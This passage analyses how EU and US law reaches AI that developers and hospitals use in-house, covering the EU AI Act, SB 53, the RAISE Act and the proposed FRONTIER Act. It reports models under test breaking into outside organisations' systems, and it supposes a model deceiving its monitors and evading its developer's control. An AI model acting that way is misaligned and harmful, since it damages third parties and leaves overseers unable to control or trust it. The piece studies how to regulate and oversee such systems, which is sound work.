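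Medical associations disagree about the direction of the reform. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine, in a position paper (EANM (2026)), calls certification too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and in-house devices. BioMed Alliance, which represents medical societies, accepts that the rules need simplifying but warns that parts of the reform could lower safety standards, weaken clinical evidence requirements and reduce transparency.

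### Is in-house medical AI high-risk?

Medical AI built in-house is usually not high-risk under Article 6(1), at least on the authorities' current reading. AI in a regulated product is high-risk under that article only if the product law requires a notified body to assess it, and device law does not require this for in-house devices. The Medical Device Coordination Group includes a table in its guidance that lists in-house devices as not meeting the high-risk test.

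If a company sells a program that looks for tumours in scans, and the program needs assessment by a notified body, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to it. They won't apply if a hospital writes the same program for its own radiologists, although the patients run the same risk. The Act's test treats the need for outside assessment as a sign of danger. This works reasonably well for commercial devices, because riskier ones need more assessment, but an in-house device escapes assessment because of who made it, however dangerous it is.

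Such a program must still meet the conditions of Article 5(5) and comply with the AI Act's bans and transparency rules. But it is exempt from duties specific to AI, such as those on training data, logging and human oversight. The same guidance acknowledges that device law does not explicitly address risks particular to AI. A system can also be high-risk under Annex III. That would include a hospital's own system for sorting emergency patients, for which the hospital would assess its own compliance, but not its tumour detector. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, but this reading closely follows the Act's wording.

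The pending reform could narrow this difference by relaxing the rules for companies. It would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. Legislators kept medical technology under the high-risk requirements when they agreed the Digital Omnibus in May 2026, but according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026), the industry will keep arguing its case in the device negotiations.

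### The American fight over laboratory tests

For decades, the United States had a much looser exemption for laboratory-developed tests, which are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over medical devices in 1976, and the agency maintained that these powers covered such tests. It generally chose not to enforce the rules against them, because most were simple and served local patients. Laboratories did not have to show that a test was necessary or tell the FDA that it existed.

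As the tests changed, that reasoning no longer fit them. A single laboratory could receive samples from all over the country and interpret them with complex software, yet legally remain the only user of its own test. In October 2023 the FDA proposed to end its general policy of non-enforcement, and issued the final rule on 6 May 2024. The rule amended the definition of in vitro diagnostic products to include those made by laboratories, and phased in the duties over four years. The FDA planned to keep waiving some of these duties, including advance review, for tests already in use. It planned to do the same for tests that a hospital system's laboratory made to meet an unmet need of its own patients, a waiver that resembled the European necessity test.

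The FDA argued that a wrong result harms a patient in the same way no matter who made the test, and that the law's definition of a device does not depend on the manufacturer. It also thought it unfair that companies selling test kits had to prove their products worked while laboratories offering similar tests did not. The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued, arguing that a laboratory test is a professional service, not a product, and that Congress had already chosen how to regulate laboratories in a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. They also warned that the cost would force laboratories to drop useful tests, especially those for rare diseases.

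On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal district court in eastern Texas, sided with the laboratories and struck down the whole rule. He held that devices are physical products, and that a laboratory's professional work does not become a device because it uses instruments and reagents. The FDA could still regulate the equipment, but the testing fell under the 1988 law. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording. The judge was interpreting an American statute and did not have to decide whether the tests were safe enough.

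Laboratories are still inspected under the 1988 law, which sets standards for their staff, their procedures and how accurately a test measures what it is supposed to. The law does not require a laboratory to prove, before using a test on patients, that doctors can learn anything useful about a patient's health from the result. For a diagnostic algorithm, that is often the most important question. The ruling does not settle the status of all AI that hospitals build, because Congress has legislated on medical software separately.

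### What conditions add

The European conditions are weaker than they look, because the hospital writes its own justification and an authority may never ask to see it. The conditions also don't limit in-house devices to small-scale use. Under the guidance, laboratories may analyse samples that arrive from elsewhere, and a large number of samples does not by itself make production industrial. A European test can therefore reach many people without leaving the building, much as American tests did. An AI system on a hospital's own server could similarly analyse scans sent from elsewhere.

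But the conditions do help an inspector. The public declaration reveals that the device exists, and the file records what the hospital believed about its safety before anything went wrong. A hospital that breaks a condition loses the exemption and has to meet the full rules. The FDA's policy of non-enforcement created no such record, so when the agency wanted to tighten control, it had to estimate how many tests were in use. By then laboratories had spent decades building a business around the exemption, and the agency had to persuade a court that it had always had the authority to regulate the tests.

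The proposed change to European diagnostics rules is brief but significant because it would remove the necessity test. A laboratory could then keep using its own product even when a commercial one that had passed outside assessment was available. The remaining conditions would still set Europe apart from the United States, but they would cover only how the laboratory makes the product.

The city with the fraud-scoring tool gets no comparable exemption, and on paper it has more AI-specific duties than a hospital with its own tumour detector. But it does not have to explain why it needs its own tool when an equivalent is on sale. Such a requirement might work badly for welfare, since a commercial fraud detector could be just as biased and harder for the city to inspect. An outside review before launch would address the risk to claimants more directly, but the Act does not require one.

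## Does the EU AI Act reach models that their developers keep in-house?

No court has yet decided whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer uses but never releases. People often confuse this question with what obligations a developer has while training and testing a model it plans to release. Pistillo distinguishes the two in the May 2026 version of his chapter on internal deployment, which deals mainly with models that stay in-house. The period before release may matter more for now. He cites METR's finding that, in early 2026, companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, which suggests that most of those internal models were going to be released.

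### How the Act reaches a system

Article 2(1) sets out whom the Act applies to, and an internal AI system can fall under it in several ways. The simplest is the own-use rule, which also covers software that a bank or a city builds for itself. A developer that gives its Dublin staff an unreleased coding agent seems to put a system into service for its own use in the EU.

Article 2(1)(a) also applies to providers that place a system on the market, which under Article 3(9) and (10) must happen in the course of a commercial activity. The Act does not define "commercial activity", so Pistillo looks for its meaning in two other EU documents. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, refers to a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. If those meanings apply to the AI Act, a company places a tool on the market when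 it gives the tool to its own employees for their work.

That argument is strained, and Pistillo himself has doubts about it. It departs from the natural meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The Blue Guide is also an awkward source for it because, under the guide as Cooley reads it, a manufacturer that makes a product for its own use does not place it on the market.

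Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU, and a developer's European office could be a deployer of the company's own system. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs a research system in its own country and shares the results with its staff in Europe.

All of these provisions require some connection with the EU, and avoiding that connection may be the easiest way for a developer to avoid the provisions. An American company that let only its Californian staff use an internal system, and kept the results in California, would have a good argument that the Act did not apply. If the company sold a product in the EU that contained code written by the system, a court might treat that code as output used in the EU, but Pistillo's example does not cover that situation.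 He notes that it remains unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

Even if the Act covers an internal research system, it imposes few duties on that system. AI research is not one of the high-risk purposes in Annex III, and the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. The duties that address the danger, such as testing for severe risks, securing the model against theft and reporting serious incidents, apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. So for a leading AI company, whether the Act covers the model matters much more than whether it covers the system.

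### Why models are harder to bring in

The EU AI Act covers a general-purpose model only if its provider places it on the market. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers that do so but does not mention putting a model into service, and Article 2(1)(b) and (c) refer only to systems. Article 3(63) narrows the coverage further by excluding pre-market research models from the definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, adds that the duties should apply once the provider has placed the model on the market. The law firm Weil's guide, *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, interprets "placing on the market" as making the model available to others in the EU, whether or not anyone pays.

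Pistillo could answer with the same broad reading of "placing on the market", but he finds another argument more persuasive. A model's weights do nothing by themselves, so a company that wants an automated researcher has to connect the model to software, data and computing power and give it permission to use them. The result is an AI system, which the company puts into service when it lets its staff use it. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the law should treat the model as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply as well. The Act would not cover a model that hasn't been built into a system, but few useful internal models are like that.

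He also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but left out general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would apply to the weaker, specialised tools and miss the most capable ones. That would be odd, but the Act already produces results of this kind, as with the hospital's in-house tumour detector, so the oddity does not prove that the reading is wrong.

The argument relies heavily on one sentence in a recital. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an analysis by another law firm, Bird & Bird, calls the sentence a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction" and criticizes the Commission for quoting it without explaining its limits. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but not to override them. Pistillo himself applies this principle to Recital 109, which seems to exempt anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research. He rejects that reading because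 the relevant article is narrower.

A developer could use the same principle against him. Article 3 defines placing on the market without mentioning integration into a system, so the recital arguably adds a trigger that the article lacks. The best reply is probably that the recital only explains a loosely worded definition. A court could well accept this reply, but it is less secure than the argument about systems, which rests on the words "own use" in the Act's definition.

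Apollo Research, Pistillo's employer, seems to have become more confident that the Act covers models kept in-house. Its *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the chapter, discussed models among the possible objections to coverage. The 2026 chapter includes them among the arguments in favour.

### Purely internal processes

According to the next sentence of Recital 97, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect people's rights. Because this sentence directly follows the integration rule, "in any case" looks like a limit on that rule. A model used in an internal research agent might therefore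 fall under the Act through the integration rule but be exempt under this sentence.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support covering only some of the models that developers keep in-house. Pistillo points out that the guidelines list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the example applies only if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU. This implies that other internal models fall outside the Act.

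The FAQ does not explain what "essential" means, so it is unclear whether AI research meets the condition. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and it would be hard to argue that the model is inessential to the products Anthropic sells. The company could reply that the condition covers only models that help deliver a service, such as a filter that checks a chatbot's answers, and not models that helped create it. The part about rights is easier to apply. An internal model that ranks job applicants affects their rights, while one that schedules computing jobs normally does not.

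Recital 97 then adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do. This may be the best textual argument for covering the most powerful internal models. On this reading, the preceding sentence exempts ordinary companies that use a modest model internally, and "always" means that the exemption does not extend to leading developers.

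But the next sentence excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model that a company uses, before placing it on the market, solely for research, development and prototyping. An excluded model can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk either, so "always" would not apply to it. A developer would naturally claim that automated AI research is such a use. The claim would be weaker if the developer's lawyers and marketing staff also used the model, since research would no longer be the sole purpose. It would also fail if building the model into an internal system already counted as placing it on the market, which is the point in dispute.

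### What counts as scientific research?

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they are built specifically for scientific research and used for that "sole purpose". An AI company could try to argue that its internal models are built and used only for scientific research.

Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow. The developer must have built the system for research and used it only for that, which rules out most general-purpose tools. Recital 25 confirms that other systems remain under the Act even if researchers use them. The recital also treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research. The Act defines neither, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals.

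REACH defines scientific research as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves how a company makes it, and can take place in a pilot plant or in full production. Pistillo takes two tests from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose. Scientific research would include training "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden objective, to study how the flaw behaves. It would also include mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers. Making better use of a company's chips, or improving the training methods behind its products, would be product-oriented. An automated researcher that helps to build the next commercial model would therefore fall outside the exclusion, so the Act could still apply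 to it.

Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals has problems. Scale alone is a poor test of what counts as scientific research, because some pure science is enormous, like the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Purpose is not much better, because an interpretability result or a new learning method might go into a product a year later. By contrast, the preamble to the EU's data protection regulation says that scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, a definition that an AI company would presumably prefer.

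Article 2(6) also leaves a loophole because it refers to systems "or" models. A company might build a system purely for scientific research on top of a general-purpose model that it trained for many uses. Pistillo suggests that the system could qualify for the exclusion even though the model would not. It is unclear whether the company would still have to meet the duties that apply to the model.

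### Research and testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development activity on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. According to Pistillo, Article 2(6) concerns AI that does research, while Article 2(8) concerns the work of making the AI, including planning experiments, pre-training the base model and fine-tuning it. He is uncertain whether the exclusion covers all of these activities.

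For a system kept in-house, the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when the system is put into service. If internal use counts as putting it into service, the exclusion ends the day staff start using it. If not, the exclusion could last as long as the company keeps the system in-house. Article 2(8) therefore can't settle whether the Act covers internal use, because the exclusion's limits depend on the answer.

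The text, reproduced in the online archive of AI laws ETO AGORA, requires the work to comply with other EU law and does not extend the exclusion to testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement.org, warns that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred. It was blurred in the Anthropic incidents of 2026, when a misconfiguration connected supposedly simulated cybersecurity tests to the internet. Those tests took place in real-world conditions in the everyday sense, but it is less clear that they did in the legal sense, which seems to assume that a company chose to test its system outside the laboratory.

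### Testing Pistillo's solution

Pistillo argues that these provisions are consistent when read in order. On this reading, the Act does not apply while a company is developing a system. It starts to apply when the company deploys the system, whether to customers or only to its own staff, unless the system is solely for scientific research. A general-purpose model comes under the Act as part of such a system, or when the company places the model on the market separately. The table applies this reading to several cases.

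| Activity | Result on Pistillo's reading | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A company pre-trains a new model and nobody uses it yet | Outside the Act | The Commission holds that risk duties have already begun |
| A safety team trains a flawed model solely to study the flaw | Outside the Act | The findings may later improve a product |
| Staff in Dublin use an unreleased model as a coding agent | System and model both covered | Recital 97's limit on purely internal processes |
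| Only staff in California use the same agent, and the results stay there | Probably outside the Act | The meaning of "in the Union" |

This solution gives effect to each article and explains why legislators would exclude laboratory work but include own use. If the Act excluded all internal deployment, it would be unclear why they wrote "own use" into the definition. Pistillo is therefore probably right about systems.

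Pistillo's case for models is weaker. It treats the integration rule as decisive and gives little weight to the sentence that follows it, and a developer could just as easily do the reverse. If a court decided that a recital can neither add nor remove a trigger, it would have to rely on Article 3 and the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", and the developer would probably win. The law's purpose favours Pistillo, since the legislators were clearly worried about powerful models, and Recital 110 mentions the risk of models training other models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also concludes that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, but does not go as far as saying that it does. The paper sensibly advises companies not to assume that in-house use keeps a model out of scope.

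### What a developer owes before release

If a company plans to sell a model, the Act will eventually apply to it, but there is disagreement about how early. The European Commission's FAQ gives several reasons to think that some duties begin during training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the computing threshold for systemic risk. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold implies, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, which is usually before launch. The provider must also assess risks from the model's development, not just from its sale or use.

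The most detailed duties are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Soares notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, explicitly including development before the model reaches the market. They may continue to develop a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so in principle a signatory could have to stop a training run halfway through.

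The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories must write a Model Report for the AI Office that describes, among other things, how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they expect to use other AI to develop the model further over the next six months. But the report is due only when the company places the model on the market, so the office may learn about months of internal use only after most of it has happened.

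The Commission similarly told Tech Policy Press, which published Soares's article, that the risk duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This follows the 2025 guidelines, under which providers are expected to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The guidelines explain little about how this works in practice. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the AI Office had promised to clarify providers' duties during development but gave no significant explanation.

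Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to development before a model reaches the market. The guidelines and the code are not binding, so they cannot overrule the article. One way to reconcile them with it is to say that releasing a model triggers duties that apply retrospectively to its whole lifecycle. After launch, the Commission could then ask a company whether it had assessed the risks during training, and penalise it if it had not. This reading is consistent with Article 2(8), but a company that cancelled a launch would have none of these duties, however dangerous the training had been.

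The Commission could instead hold that the duties bind a company as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to release. This reading fits the early notification better, and the FAQ refers to notifying the AI Office about models "to be placed on the EU market". But it is harder to reconcile with Article 2(8), and a company can change its intentions or claim to have changed them.

The Act could also reach many in-house versions if they legally count as the same model as a released one. This argument doesn't depend on the integration rule or a stretched definition of the market. Bird & Bird explain that the guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run. Suppose a company releases a chatbot and keeps a version from the same run, with fewer safeguards, for its own researchers. If the two are legally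 one model, that model is already on the market, and Article 2(8) no longer exempts work on the internal version. The argument would not cover a model from a new pre-training run, which is where the biggest jumps in capability are likely to occur.

### The first enforcement test

The dispute became practical in 2026, when models under test got into other organisations' systems. The Commission had already implied that the Act can apply to an accident during testing when it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file the required report on the May incident involving OpenAI models and RubyGems. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time because its enforcement powers only took effect in August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports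 that those powers include evaluating models before release.

Soares reported that by 21 September the Commission had sent AI providers its first formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts on 9 October that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models.

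Virkkunen did not name the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI case concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the Anthropic case concerns a recent model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the Euronews article at length, both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

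Lawyers objected that both incidents happened during testing, before the companies had placed the models on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's text supports that last point, since putting into service means supplying a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face.

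A Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but not which provision allows it to. The Act does not list an escape among the events that bring a model under it. An effect on the EU market helps define systemic risk, but only for models that already count as general-purpose models under the Act. The Commission might be able to use the exception for real-world testing, or it could look for a model that was already on the market. Tech Policy Press reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent that broke into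 Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. For that model, the Commission would need something like Pistillo's integration rule, or proof that the model came from the same pre-training run as a released one.

By December a different theory had emerged. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that cites people familiar with the matter as saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory fits the lifecycle duties in the Code of Practice and would not require the Commission to treat an escape as a form of supply. But it conflicts more directly with Article 2(8) and is hard to reconcile with the official's assurance that the Commission won't enforce the Act during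 testing.

The legal theory could also affect the outcome for the two companies. If the Commission must show an effect on the EU market, its case against Anthropic depends on whom the model attacked. The Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches hit any organisations based in the EU. A case based on failure to assess risk would not depend on where the victims were.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company. Bloomberg reported that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

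A fine may be the Commission's most useful power against a model that never leaves the company. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does little if it has no customers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut one model down and was now using another. He suggests that regulators should specify which safeguards they can require, which might include cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That would address the immediate danger better than a recall, but it would also mean regulating how a company runs its laboratory, where the Commission's authority is most in doubt.

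## What do US laws require of AI used inside the company that made it?

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI apply to a company that has trained, or started to train, a very large model. European lawyers disagree about whether a model that its developer keeps in-house has ever reached the market, but that question hardly matters under these two laws. Both also explicitly mention internal use. However, they mostly require companies to provide information, and each company decides much of what that information includes.

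The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed it in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. The amendments also delayed enforcement, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

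### What the two states ask for

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

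The laws deal only with extreme risks. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition covers risks from a model's development, storage and use as well as its release. It would not cover an internal model that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants.

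Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, several of which concern models that nobody outside the company can use. The company must explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

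That last requirement works indirectly. The company writes its own review procedure, and the state can penalise it for departing from that procedure. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. No official has to approve the decision either.

Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to an office within the Department of Financial Services. The company can ask the New York office to approve a different reasonable schedule. In California the company can set the schedule itself and inform the state in writing.

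Both laws require companies to report "critical safety incidents" and to state whether the incident involved internal use. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

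The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-ins during testing would probably not have qualified, since public accounts mention no injuries and Anthropic found no concealment in its own cases.

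California also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or breaking SB 53. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer who uses the model every day but has no role in safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

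Both laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government from the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract requiring secrecy about an internal model might therefore override the duty to send California a summary of the model's risks.

### Three gaps, checked against the text

Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, the two state laws, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in all four. The scope is unclear for internal systems, assessments happen at fixed points while the systems keep changing, and regulators lack the information needed to notice a problem.

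Their main complaint about the scope of the state laws is that neither defines "extensively". A company could measure extensive use by how many staff use a model, how long they use it, or how much they rely on the results. The statutes do leave this open, but the word appears only in the requirement about the company's review. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries have no such threshold, so a company can't escape them by arguing that only a small team uses the model.

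The more serious weakness may be the phrase "any assessment". Neither law specifies how often or how thoroughly a company must assess a model it uses internally. If a company's framework provides for a full assessment only once a model reaches a high level of ability, the company may have nothing to summarise before then.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A well-funded laboratory that trained a huge model but sold nothing could have revenue below $500 million, which would exempt it from producing a framework or quarterly summaries. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. The laws apply whether or not a model is sold, but tying some requirements to revenue matters most for a company that keeps all its AI in-house.

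Kwon and Casper's second gap concerns timing. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily, connecting it to new tools and building it into more of its work. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single change looked significant. A company can also copy one assessed system into several versions that develop separately. Europe's Code of Practice tries to address this by tying reassessment to changes such as new tools or more computing power, but the provider judges whether a change is material.

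The state laws require companies to define when they consider a model "substantially modified". But that criterion determines when a company must publish a new transparency report, which is due only when it deploys a model to a third party. For a model kept in-house, the quarterly summary is the only regular update, and in California the company can change the interval. New York could tighten its rules without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements. Kwon and Casper acknowledge, however, that rules which reach too far into development would burden legitimate research.

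The third gap, missing information, is the best supported by the text. The states receive summaries rather than test results, and neither law lets officials inspect a model or demand the data behind a summary. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a company some reason to be honest, but an official would need another source to find out that a statement was false. New York, unlike California, requires a large developer to file a statement identifying the company, its owners and its contacts before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials will at least know which companies to ask. The statement doesn't have to list the company's models unless the office asks for that.

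Parts of the study are now out of date. Illinois has passed a third state law, SB 315, which will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. This requirement still goes further than anything in the two laws Kwon and Casper examined. In Congress, newer proposals address internal use much more directly than the federal bill in their comparison.

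### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company with offices in San Francisco and New York finishes a frontier model in January 2027. Staff in both offices use it heavily until the end of June, when the company retires it without releasing it. The company has revenue well above $500 million and sends its summaries at the end of each quarter. On 10 April it discovers that the model has been deceiving its monitors in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

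| Date | What California learns | What New York learns |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | The company's general framework, from its website | The framework, plus the company's owners and contacts |
| January | Nothing about the model | Nothing about the model |
| End of March | A summary of any internal-use assessment, unless the company has chosen a later date | The same, unless the office has agreed to a later date |
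| April | The incident, by 25 April | The incident, by 13 April |
| End of June | A second summary | A second summary |

So for the first three months, neither state has to be told that the model exists. If the company had told California it would report every six months, and that schedule counted as reasonable, the state might first read about the model in the incident report. A safety employee could go to the attorney general sooner, but only if that person were willing to take the risk.

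The public would learn even less. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report because it never deploys the model. Both laws exempt the summaries and incident reports from public-records requests. The incident might appear in the anonymised annual reports that the two offices send to their governors and legislators, but those reports leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

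Suppose an official reads the summary in March and finds it alarming. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to send a required document, misleads the state, misses an incident report or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that operates without New York's disclosure statement owes a further $1,000 a day, which would total $181,000 over the whole six months.

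But the company in this example has broken no rule. It followed its framework and reported on time, and a high risk that a company describes honestly does not in itself violate either law. Gluck lists court orders among the remedies in New York, but the amended text published by the New York State Senate provides only for monetary penalties. Neither law lets officials suspend the model, though they could pass the information to another agency, including a federal one, or look for authority in another law.

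The RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it might not apply to a model that nobody in the state had developed or used. A company could keep an internal model out of New York much more easily than a commercial chatbot.

### What Washington has offered so far

No federal statute sets comparable duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress on 29 September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, which is far more than a summary. However, its main sanction for developers that don't comply is a ban on deploying the model, which the bill defines as giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system for years, technically in breach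 of its duty to take part, without the government finding out.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that, according to the congressional reporter Mollenkamp, established voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. This may give the government an early look at models that companies are about to launch, since a favourable review could be useful to them. A company that doesn't plan to launch its model has less reason to volunteer. The White House Accord that companies signed in September is also voluntary.

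Two days after the order, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives published a much longer proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced on 23 July that the same group had introduced a bill based on that proposal. The bill is the most thorough attempt yet to regulate internal use in American law. The table compares the two state laws with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and its sponsors' summary of the later sections.

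| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own review | Before "extensive" internal use | Before "extensive" internal use | Before any internal use |
| Risk summaries | Every three months, or as the company decides | Every three months, or as the state agrees | Every three months, or as the Commerce Department agrees |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
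| Outside check | Whatever the company's framework provides | Whatever the company's framework provides | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for very large developers |
| Power to stop internal use | None | None | Temporary order by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation | $10 million per violation per day for defying an order |

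The bill removes the word "extensively" and would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, companies might have had to report several of the 2026 break-ins. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a government-licensed verifier, who could examine unredacted records and systems, including those for internal use. The verifier would report at least every six months, so a model in use from January to June could be introduced and retired between two reports. However, the verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of identifying it.

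The emergency power is the largest change. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in court.

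In the retired model example, the April incident could have led to an order that stopped staff from using the model. The state laws provide for no such order. However, the bill keeps a revenue test, so a developer only has to produce a framework or quarterly summaries if it has more than $50 million in revenue over three years, as well as $1 billion in AI spending. A laboratory that sold almost nothing would be exempt from those duties but could still be subject to an emergency order.

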